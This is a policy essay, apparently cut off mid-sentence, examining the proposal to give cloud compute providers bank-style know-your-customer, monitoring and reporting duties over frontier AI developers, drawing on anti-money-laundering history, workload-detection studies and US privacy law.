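# Regulating Cloud Compute Providers on the Model of Banks

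## What banks must do, and how well it has worked

One proposal in AI governance is to give cloud companies that supply very large amounts of computing power the duties that banks already have: identifying their customers, keeping records on them, watching for certain kinds of activity and sometimes refusing service. A compute provider would be an intermediary between a regulator and an AI developer, much as a bank is between the authorities and a money launderer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) draws on bank rules to design such a scheme for the United States. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for providers, as securers of AI systems, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

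A private body that helps a regulator watch or restrain a third party is called a regulatory intermediary. Banks are one example. Heim and colleagues also mention airlines, which check passengers' identities and must sometimes deny boarding. A compute provider is a company that supplies large-scale computing power for AI work, either to paying customers or to its own AI teams. This includes firms like Meta, which runs its data centres mostly for itself. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. Building them takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Many developers rent these chips, so the provider has information about the developer that a government lacks.

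### The duties in order

Suppose a man who has made money from fraud forms a shell company in Delaware called Larkspur Holdings. Larkspur has a legal identity, so it can own property and hold a bank account, but it has no staff and makes nothing. According to *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, most shell companies serve lawful purposes, and one costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. They attract criminals because investigators who follow the money may get no further than the company.

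When Larkspur applies for an account at an American bank, the bank must first collect and check the company's name, address and identifying number. This customer identification shows that Larkspur exists, but not who is behind it, so the bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The US definition that Egan and Heim cite covers anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25 percent of the ownership, directly or indirectly. The fraudster therefore still counts as a beneficial owner if he puts a second shell company between himself and Larkspur, though he can lie to the bank and offer a friend's passport instead of his own.

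Next the bank assesses the risk. Larkspur has no visible business and plans to send large sums abroad, so the bank should rate it high-risk and carry out enhanced due diligence, a deeper investigation into where the money comes from and what the payments are for. A village bakery would get much less scrutiny. Matching scrutiny to risk in this way is called the risk-based approach. The steps so far make up most of a know-your-customer (KYC) check, though the bank keeps checking for as long as it serves the customer.

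Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. Suppose the owner told the bank to expect $20,000 a month in consulting fees, but $900,000 arrives in one week from eleven strangers and leaves for Cyprus the next day. The bank must then send the authorities a suspicious activity report. It doesn't need proof, and it may not warn the customer. With some exemptions, the bank must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it seems suspicious.

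These duties rest on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later amendments, notably the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury, enforces them, conducts investigations, and collects banks' reports in a database that police and prosecutors can search. The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. FATF cannot make law, but governments write its 40 recommendations into their own statutes. It also publishes lists of countries whose safeguards fall short, so that banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Egan and Heim note that in August 2023 the high-risk list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

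The proposal for compute providers mainly borrows banks' customer checks, which protect the public from what customers do through the bank. Much of bank regulation instead protects the public from the failure of the bank itself. Capital requirements, for example, make a bank fund itself partly with its shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do.

### Thirteen quiet years, then structuring

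For a long time US banks mostly ignored the reporting rules. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972, but according to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce it until 1985. In February of that year the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to a felony, because it had exchanged $1.2 billion in cash with nine banks abroad without filing the required reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Probers Still Zero in on Bank of Boston*, the bank paid a record $500,000, which works out to about four cents for every $100 unreported.

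The penalty was small, but it had an effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986) records that the tax authorities received 68,218 cash reports in January 1985 and more than 270,000 a month after the case broke. Larger penalties followed: $2.25 million for Crocker National Bank in August 1985, for 7,877 unreported transactions, and then $4.75 million for Bank of America (Los Angeles Times, *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*). Egan and Heim conclude that non-compliance can persist until somebody is penalized. The episode supports them, although the figures count only the reports filed and don't show how many launderers were caught as a result.

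Customers adapted as well. With $27,000 in cash, Larkspur's owner can make three deposits of $9,000 on different days or at different banks, each below the reporting threshold. Splitting a large activity into smaller ones to avoid a report is called structuring. Egan and Heim credit the 2001 PATRIOT Act with making it a crime, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring* dates the ban to October 1986, when Congress acted because several appeals courts had held that structuring was legal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was unlawful, and they had to drop many pending cases. That September, 22 years after the reporting threshold was introduced, Congress gave prosecutors a ban they could readily use by removing this requirement. Since then, they have had to prove only that the person meant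 to evade the report.

The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has never changed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023, and that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Banks and other institutions filed some 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), and law enforcement agencies looked at only a small percentage of them. But the IRS, whose criminal investigators use the data heavily, puts the median amount in the reports they use at between $12,000 and $12,543, so a threshold of $72,880 would eliminate at least half of those reports.

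### Testing the gatekeepers

The best evidence on whether anyone checks customers properly, which counts of reports cannot show, comes from a series of field experiments by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. In the first, *Global Shell Games*, they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 corporate service providers, the firms that form and sell shell companies, in 182 countries. They randomly assigned the customer profiles, some of which looked harmless while others showed signs of corruption or terrorist financing. They looked at whether each firm offered a company and what proof of identity it asked for.

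Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none at all. Firms that received an email explaining the rules were no more likely to follow them, even when it mentioned penalties. An offer to pay extra for ignoring the rules made firms less likely to ask for certified documents. One firm offered anonymous incorporation for an additional $25. Firms in offshore centres complied more often than those elsewhere. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) uses the same data to show that a customer must approach, on average, more than 25 firms in offshore centres before one offers an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and around 10 in the rich countries that had written the rules.

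The team repeated the exercise in 2020–21, after a decade of new law on beneficial ownership. Non-compliant replies rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of all approaches. The two pools of firms differed, so the rise may not reflect a real change, but there is little sign of improvement. Findley and colleagues speculate that much of the decade's effort went into public registers of owners that nobody verifies, such as Britain's, which included a false entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

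Corporate service providers are not banks, and many countries, including the United States, did not license them at the time. In the first round, Findley and colleagues found that firms in several countries that did regulate them almost always asked for documents. Their 2022 comparison of laws with behaviour offers weaker evidence in the same direction, with differences in the written rules associated with about 17 percent of the variation between jurisdictions in how firms behaved. Rules can therefore change conduct, at least where someone licenses and audits the firms.

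Banks have been under such supervision for decades, and the third experiment tested them. The researchers formed 12 real shell companies, in places from New Zealand to Papua New Guinea, and sought accounts from about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes the design. If the risk-based approach worked, the Papua New Guinea company should have faced harder questions than the New Zealand one. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks barely distinguished high-risk from low-risk customers, if at all. Inquiries with signs of terrorist financing did draw more refusals and more often went unanswered. But a company with $30 million in annual revenue fared much like one with $500,000. Banks that weighed risk against profit would be unlikely to behave this way,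 and the researchers think habit and standard procedure may explain the results better.

The emails showed only how banks first responded. A bank might have asked for more information before opening an account, and the experiment could not test how it would monitor the account afterwards. Still, Findley and colleagues quote two FATF leaders who had reached a similar view. David Lewis, then its executive secretary, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate". Marcus Pleyer, its president, complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers made sure forms were complete without looking at the real risks.

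The rules can also lead a bank that finds investigation expensive to drop a whole category of customer, such as money-transfer firms or charities that work in war zones, a practice known as de-risking. The experiment found similar behavior on a small scale. ICIJ reports that banks faced with signs of secrecy or terrorism tended to accept or reject the company instead of looking into it. Because the experiment used emails from invented customers, it could not measure how many honest customers lose their accounts this way. But the incentive is clear, since a bank that turns away everyone in a suspect category runs no risk of a fine over a launderer among them.

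### What the system catches and what it costs

The harshest estimate comes from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which put the effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent. According to his calculation, which Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) reproduces, authorities recover around $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, over a hundred times what the authorities recover. Scoop reported that an earlier study by Pol found national interception rates from 0.1 to 3.3 percent.

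Both parts of that fraction are uncertain. Nobody observes total criminal income, and Pol warns that the data are poorly validated. The cost figures are also open to question, because Egan and Heim take them from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. Those figures are $40.7 billion for the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. Even if every number were off by a factor of five, recoveries would remain a small fraction of the cost. Judge and Kashyap (2024) conclude more mildly in *Anti-Money Laundering* that the regime is complicated and expensive and looks far from effective, although its efficacy is hard to measure.

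Confiscated money is a narrow test, however. Bank records also help convict people for the fraud or drug dealing behind the money, and some would-be launderers presumably give up or pay more to hide it, though no one has a good count of them. Structuring is indirect evidence of deterrence, because people would not bother to split their deposits to avoid a report they thought harmless.

Official figures on the reports' value to investigators are available, but they need careful reading. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million cash reports in fiscal 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025), and 87 percent of the cases that IRS investigators recommended for prosecution had a related filing. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, citing FinCEN's annual review, reports that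 users ran more than 63.9 million searches of the data in fiscal 2025 and that 90 percent of the agencies and other partners FinCEN surveyed called it valuable. *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that IRS investigators checked 94 percent of their cases against the data.

But the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank and a critic of the regime, pointed out that only 11.7 percent of IRS investigations began with a suspicious activity report, and 9.2 percent with a cash report. Cato estimates the year's total at 2,631 investigations, so roughly 300 would have started from a suspicious activity report. Institutions filed about 4.8 million of those reports that year. Other agencies use them too, so the full number of investigations they led to is higher. The pattern suggests that the records are more useful for investigating existing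 suspects than for finding new ones. Teams that review the filings in 94 federal court districts do find new leads, and the IRS credits them with seizing $385.4 million over three fiscal years. On the LexisNexis estimate, compliance in the United States costs that much about every four days.

### The American retreat of 2025 and 2026

When Egan and Heim wrote, the United States was about to close its best-known gap by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN under the Corporate Transparency Act. FinCEN launched a database for these reports in January 2024, but exempted domestic companies in March 2025. On 11 August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete what Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in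 the country must still report their foreign owners. The Treasury justified the change by citing the burden on millions of law-abiding small businesses.

FinCEN has loosened the banks' own duties as well. An order of February 2026 ended the requirement to identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the bank must still identify them when the company opens its first account, and again if it learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform that would judge banks' programmes by their effectiveness and not by technical compliance. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could bring certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running it. The proposal addresses the complaint about box-ticking, but it would also limit enforcement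 in a field where, in 1985, banks began to file reports in earnest only after one of them was convicted.

The owner of Larkspur, the Delaware company, therefore no longer has to give his name to FinCEN's database. If the bank asked for his passport and he gave his own, the bank's copy may be the only record that connects him to the company.

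## What the proposal asks of compute providers

The proposal has a narrow version and a wide one. Egan and Heim published the narrow one in October 2023. Under it, compute providers would check anyone who buys more than a set amount of computing power, called a compute threshold, the way a bank should check a customer like Larkspur Holdings. Checking every AI developer this closely would burden the industry and produce more information than anyone could use, so Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that covers only developers of frontier AI. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

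Heim, Egan and six colleagues published the wider version of the proposal in March 2024, with customer checks as only one part of the scheme. Besides banks and airlines, it cites telecoms companies, which some governments require to retain data on their customers' activities. The table gives an example duty for each of the proposal's four roles for compute providers.

| Role | Example of a duty | Nearest duty of a bank | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
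|---|---|---|---|
| Securing | Stop thieves from copying a customer's model | None in the money-laundering rules | Good against opportunists, inadequate against state-backed hackers |
| Keeping records | Record which customer used which chips, and for how long | Keeping customer and transaction records | High, since providers already do this for billing |
| Verifying | Check that a customer who claims to run a chatbot isn't training a new model | Comparing payments with the customer's stated business | Likely for identity, type of job and amount of computing; not for code or data |
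| Enforcing | Refuse chips to a developer that lacks a required licence | Refusing or closing an account | High for whole accounts, not yet possible for single models |

Securing differs from the other roles because the provider protects the customer's own property. The public benefits indirectly, because a thief could misuse a stolen model. Heim and colleagues compare this role to the security rules for data centres that hold medical records or defence data. The provider guards the building, updates the hardware's built-in software and keeps customers' systems apart, while the customer remains responsible for its own staff and access controls.

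### One customer, from first order to cut-off

Suppose a start-up called Marlow AI wants to rent 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The provider would learn of the order early, because orders this large cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would first collect Marlow's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and lists of directors and board members. It would also record the date of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number of each beneficial owner and key staff member.

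The provider checks all this against government registers. Egan and Heim hoped a US ownership database would help, but it no longer covers domestic firms, so the provider has to make more of its own enquiries. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing enhanced due diligence from banks, which can go as far as commissioning intelligence reports on a customer's owners. A bank could hardly afford such checks on every customer, but a compute provider would have very few customers of this size.

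Marlow must also outline what it will use the chips for and whether it will sublet any. The provider then checks Marlow against a high-risk profile set by the government and reports any match. Egan and Heim suggest possible criteria for that profile, including being on a US sanctions or export-control list, having owners with strong ties to a country of concern, using money of unclear origin, and ordering far more compute than the leading models of the day require.

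Once Marlow starts work, the provider has to keep count. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and the simplest version needs only billing data and an assumption about how hard the chips work:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Heim and colleagues apply the method to a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110 of 2023. They estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, but they do not give the peak speed they assumed. A standard figure is about 989 trillion operations a second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that peak speed and 34 percent utilisation, one chip performs roughly 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a customer would need only about 38,000 chips to reach the threshold. The customer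 would need 60,000 if utilisation were nearer 22 percent. A regulator that relied on the higher number might ignore a customer with 45,000 chips who could cross the threshold within 90 days.

At the same speed and 34 percent utilisation, Marlow's 20,000 chips would reach the threshold after about 172 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent, which Marlow would reach on about days 86 and 138. If the provider still hasn't completed the KYC check when Marlow reaches the threshold, it must end Marlow's access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to come near the threshold without crossing it, since most use far less computing power and frontier developers use far more.

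The count will usually exceed what went into any one model, because Marlow may run failed experiments or leave chips idle. Egan and Heim estimate that total use during development is two to four times that of the training itself. Readings of chip activity, memory traffic and power can improve the estimate, but it remains an upper limit because the provider cannot tell which operations contributed to which model.

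A customer may legally cross the threshold, just as a bank customer may deposit more than $10,000. Marlow could lose access to its chips if it turns out to be on a prohibited list, lacks a legally required licence, or has misdescribed its work. The provider could also stop just one job or reduce the number of chips while it investigates. Egan and Heim see this as an advantage over export controls, because a provider can switch off access at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip once it has gone abroad. But Heim and colleagues note that the US government would need new legal powers to halt training runs through providers.

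Providers also need oversight. Banks reported little before the Bank of Boston case, so Egan and Heim call for substantial penalties for deliberate non-compliance and suggest rewards for whistleblowers. A new unit in the US Department of Commerce would run the scheme, and an international body modelled on FATF would align standards between countries.

### Telling training from other work

Providers would need workload classification, which means inferring the type of job a customer is running without reading the customer's code or data. They can't infer this from the number of operations alone, because a company running a popular chatbot may use as much computing power as one training a new model.

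Providers can infer from billing data that a customer who orders tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network probably plans to train a large model. Power and network data provide further evidence. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, pass data between them in recognisable patterns and exchange little data with the internet. They learned from interviews with six commercial providers that the industry often collects such data already to improve its service. The patterns will change as algorithms and chips do, so providers would have to keep updating their methods.

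Heim and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95 percent as evidence that classification can work. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used readings of chip activity, memory, temperature and power from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelled data as 3,430 AI training jobs run on V100 chips, which are two generations older than the H100. The classifier had to identify which kind of neural network each job was training. It was not tested on distinguishing training from other workloads, such as running a chatbot or a weather forecast, which is what a regulator would need. Weiss and colleagues also appear to have divided their data by chip and not by job, so readings from one job could have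 been in both the training and the test set, which would inflate the measured accuracy.

Heim and colleagues have three reservations of their own about this kind of research:

- Researchers mostly produced the data by running jobs themselves, with more uniform software and datasets than real customers would use.
- The experiments covered only a few hardware set-ups and scales.
- Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

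A classifier with a 5 percent error rate can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, and 10 of them are training runs that the rules cover. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job will flag about 10 covered runs and about 50 of the other 990 jobs. About five out of six flags will be wrong because covered runs are so rare.

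Heim and colleagues would therefore use the classifier to check what customers have declared, and would follow up doubtful cases. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more willing to inspect harmless jobs to avoid missing a dangerous one. They think the extra inspections are acceptable because so few companies can afford frontier training. That seems reasonable if an inspection is a few questions, but less so if the customer has to show its code to a regulator.

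Recent experiments come closer to what a regulator needs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip for five seconds at a time. From these measurements, a classifier could distinguish training, inference (the everyday use of a trained model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power use of a whole facility. When the operator did not try to hide anything, its method detected at least 96 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of other jobs. In the example above, that would give about 10 correct flags and 10 false ones, a far more manageable caseload.

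Both teams also tested their methods against operators who try to hide training. After Gargiulo and Kulp hardened their detector, it caught training at least 99 percent of the time for three of the four evasion strategies they tried. Kimpson and colleagues found one strategy that often hid training for five minutes at a time, but over a full day they caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, that strategy also required roughly two to four times as much computing power for the same result.

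Monitoring doesn't have to slow the customer down either. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) classifies jobs from readings that the chips always make available. Still, results from one chip and a simulated facility may not hold in a working data centre with tens of thousands of chips and many kinds of customer. Heim and colleagues' doubts about realistic data and scale therefore remain, even though the error rates have improved.

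### What a customer could prove

A provider cannot tell from classification what data a model was trained on, or whether its developer ran a required safety test. It could find out by reading the customer's code and data, but Heim and colleagues consider that unacceptable. Confidential computing is a possible alternative. Chips such as the H100 include a protected area that hides code and data even from the provider, and they can also produce evidence of chosen facts about what ran inside it. Marlow could use this evidence to prove that its model obtained a certain result on a safety test, or that it did not train on a certain dataset, without revealing anything else.

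According to Heim and colleagues, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use as of 2024, and researchers had done less work on proofs about training than on audits of finished models. The hardware could also make ordinary monitoring more reliable. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), hardware-backed measurements would give a regulator more confidence that a report came from the chips in question.

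But confidential computing also hides whatever the customer chooses not to prove. In 2023, Egan and Heim mentioned it chiefly as a reason providers would struggle to verify what customers tell them. Confidential computing would help a regulator most if the law made certain proofs a condition of renting the chips.

### Splitting a run, and what the threshold misses

Just as bank customers can split cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a developer could split a large training run between several providers so that none of them sees enough to trigger a check. A provider can fairly easily detect a run split between its own data centres, because it can see all of them. To detect one split between companies, providers would have to compare records. Egan and Heim suggest cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers two providers have in common. They also ask the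 US government to clarify whether antitrust law allows competitors to share such information.

Heim and colleagues reply that splitting a run would be very hard in practice. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold lies just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part of a next-generation run below it. Few companies have enough chips, and using so many providers would attract attention.

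This reply holds for a model that needs 10^27 operations when the threshold is 10^26, but not for one that needs 1.5 × 10^26, which two providers could handle without either reaching the threshold. As algorithms improve, the same model also needs fewer operations. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^26 in two years. Unless the government lowers the threshold, the reply holds for a secret run at the frontier but not for one that follows two years behind.

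The technical obstacles have shrunk as well. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large system required chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes new algorithms that reduce the communication between separate groups of chips, often by a factor of as much as 500. Start-ups have used them to train models with around 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet links between continents, although these models performed worse than others of similar size. Kryś, Sharma and Egan conclude that the algorithms make splitting a training run "significantly more feasible". They are unsure how likely anyone is to try, but find that work on customer checks and monitoring is progressing too slowly to counter the risk.

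Seferis and Fist (who was also an author of the 2024 paper) are more optimistic. They conclude that regulators could probably detect split runs if providers shared records of large jobs with one another or with a central body. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, which would support the argument that a developer could not find enough hosts to split a run. But hosting a tenth of a run takes far fewer chips than hosting all of it, so more companies could do it. Seferis and Fist also say their method would fail if developers learn to train the parts of a model with almost no communication between them. The record-sharing that the method requires exists only in part.

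Some training may not involve a compute provider. Kryś and colleagues distinguish training that one developer coordinates across several data centres from decentralised training, in which many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Folding@home, a volunteer project for scientific computing, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, though its calculations were very different from AI training. A decentralised run would have no provider to play the bank's role. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do instead, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using intelligence agencies.

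*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses an objection from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, that AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it through chips would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The paper itself warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Kryś and colleagues expect less change at the frontier, because splitting a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and the largest companies can adopt the new algorithms too. If they are right, providers will still see the most capable models being trained but may miss some weaker ones that follow.

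How much that matters depends on what the weaker models can do. *The Closing Window* points out that a training threshold works only if models below it are not dangerous, and this is becoming harder to assume. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and they perform better when given more computing power to do so. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may therefore be more capable than its training compute suggests. The boundary between training and use has also blurred, because developers now improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Much of that work looks to a provider like inference, and Kryś and colleagues note that this later stage of training is particularly easy to spread over many locations.

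Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme. Heim and colleagues included it. Compute accounting works equally well for training and inference, so a government could set a threshold for a customer's total use. That would cover models that reason at length, but also every popular chatbot, however harmless.

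## Where the comparison with banks holds and where it fails

A threshold for total use would bring more customers into the scheme, but it would not settle whether a compute provider is the right body to check them. The proposal assumes that whatever makes banks suitable gatekeepers is also true of compute providers. Neither Egan and Heim nor Heim and colleagues set this argument out step by step. The five premises below are a reconstruction, and they might word them differently:

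1. Frontier developers depend on a few compute providers.
2. Those providers are independent enough to check the developers.
3. The law lets providers look at what they need to see.
4. There is a recognisable wrong for them to report.
5. Customers who dislike the checks cannot simply leave.

### Do developers depend on a few providers?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. By comparison, Findley and colleagues approached about 5,000 banks in their shell-company experiment. Heim and colleagues see the small number of providers as an advantage, because a regulator could supervise each one closely and each would screen several developers.

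Some frontier developers rent almost all of their computing power, while others rent almost none. The table combines estimates and ownership information from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with computing power given as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Outside providers |
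| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Outside providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceX |

On these estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that rent, account for about 48 percent of the total. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. The estimates also cover all uses of the chips, including inference. OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and inference in 2025, and most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI gives no separate figure for training on rented chips, so "about half" is only a rough guide to how much frontier training outside providers host.

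Having few providers also has drawbacks that Heim and colleagues discuss less. A bank that closes the account of Larkspur, the Delaware shell company, loses a few fees, but a cloud provider that cut off OpenAI could lose billions, because OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. A small developer like the imaginary Marlow AI, by contrast, would have almost no alternatives if a handful of providers turned it away as too risky. Heim and colleagues worry that compliance costs could keep small providers out and concentrate the market further, though they expect the effect to be limited because the duties apply only to very large workloads.

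The premise holds, provided that "provider" includes companies that supply themselves.

### Are providers independent enough?

Banks also have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from the customers they check. But a bank does not usually own part of a customer like Larkspur or compete with it.

Google holds around 25 percent of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* When Google trains a model, the same company has designed the chips, runs the data centre and develops the model. If Google's data-centre staff had to report on Google DeepMind, they would be reporting on their own employer, as bank staff would be if Larkspur's owner also ran their bank.

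Anthropic's case is less extreme but more complicated. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Heim and colleagues warn that such close financial ties create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both sides profit from rapid progress. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it could be tempted to use the checks to learn a rival's plans or slow it down. The same goes for SpaceX, which develops its own models and rents chips to both Anthropic and Google.

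Heim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose several remedies. Governments could license compute providers, as they do operators of other critical infrastructure, and make the licence or the supply of advanced chips depend on compliance. Inspectors could make spot checks using a register of chip sales, although the register would also have to cover the chips that Google designs for its own use. Employees could report violations through a whistleblower scheme, for which Egan and Heim suggest financial rewards. In the longer term, prudential rules, the kind that keep banks sound, could require some distance between provider and developer. Competition authorities could also restrict the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

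For developers that run their own data centres, Heim and colleagues look to financial regulators' experience with corporations that own banks. A car maker that owns a bank might use depositors' money to prop up its car business, so US law generally limits a bank's loans to any one affiliate to 10 percent of the bank's capital. This remedy would be hard to apply to computing power, because a similar cap would stop Google from using most of its chips for its own models, which is a large part of why it has them.

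Spot checks and whistleblowers are more promising because they work even if the provider is not independent. But both rely on the regulator inspecting the developer directly, without the intermediary that the bank model was supposed to supply. A data-centre company with no stake in its customer and no models of its own comes closest to a bank, even if it depends heavily on one contract. The premise of an independent provider fails for the frontier as a whole, because around half the computing power is in-house and much of the rest comes from investors or rivals.

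### May providers lawfully look?

American banks can give the government so much customer information partly because of *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents had obtained the cheques and deposit slips of a man suspected of distilling untaxed whisky from his banks, without telling him. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not protect these records because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, under which federal agencies must generally notify customers and let them object before obtaining their records. The Act still allows the reports that other laws require of banks, and it protects only individuals and small partnerships, not companies like Larkspur.

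The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows how far cloud data may differ from bank records. Police investigating the robbery of a credit union obtained phone location data from Google. The government argued that the suspect had voluntarily shared the data with Google and that obtaining only two hours of it did not count as a search. The Court rejected both arguments. It contrasted location data with bank records and compared it to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), a client alert from a law firm that advises technology companies, notes that *Miller* remains good law and that it is unclear how far the new ruling extends to other cloud data. But it expects courts to protect material more readily the more a customer treats it as their own.

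On that reasoning, the number of chips Marlow rents is much like a deposit slip, since the provider needs it to send a bill. Marlow's code and training data are more like documents in a locked drawer. Lu (2025) drew a similar line before the Court decided *Chatrie*, arguing in *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in a Harvard law journal, that the Constitution probably does not protect usage figures but does protect encrypted content.

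Power readings are harder to categorize. They come from the provider's own equipment, but a classifier uses them to infer what the customer is doing. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that police searched a house when they pointed a thermal camera at it, even though the camera recorded only heat. That ruling relied heavily on the special status of the home, so a data centre would probably get less protection. No court appears to have decided the question.

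A second difficulty is that requiring a company to search its systems can change its legal status. A private company may examine files on its own systems without involving the Fourth Amendment, but courts may treat it as a government agent if it does so mainly to help the government. Lu draws a comparison with the US rules on images of child abuse, which require online companies to report such images when they find them but don't require them to search. Several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are not government agents. For the same reason, a rule that made compute providers report only what they already knew would probably be safe, but one that made them inspect training data might not be. The more a government demands of providers, the more likely it is to need a warrant. This hardly matters for billing data, in which customers have little protected privacy.

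Encryption raises a First Amendment problem, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Lu expects courts to let the government require a provider to report 20,000 chips in use for 90 days, since that is a statement of fact. But Lu argues that forcing a provider to write software to break its own encryption would be compelled speech, because the code would contradict the privacy the company promises its customers. The question came up in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the courts could settle it. Some scholars reply that purely functional code is not speech. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has also argued that encrypting something cannot by itself create a right to privacy, any more than writing it in a foreign language would. Other writers, whom Lu cites, answer that anyone can learn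 a foreign language, but people without the key cannot read encrypted text.

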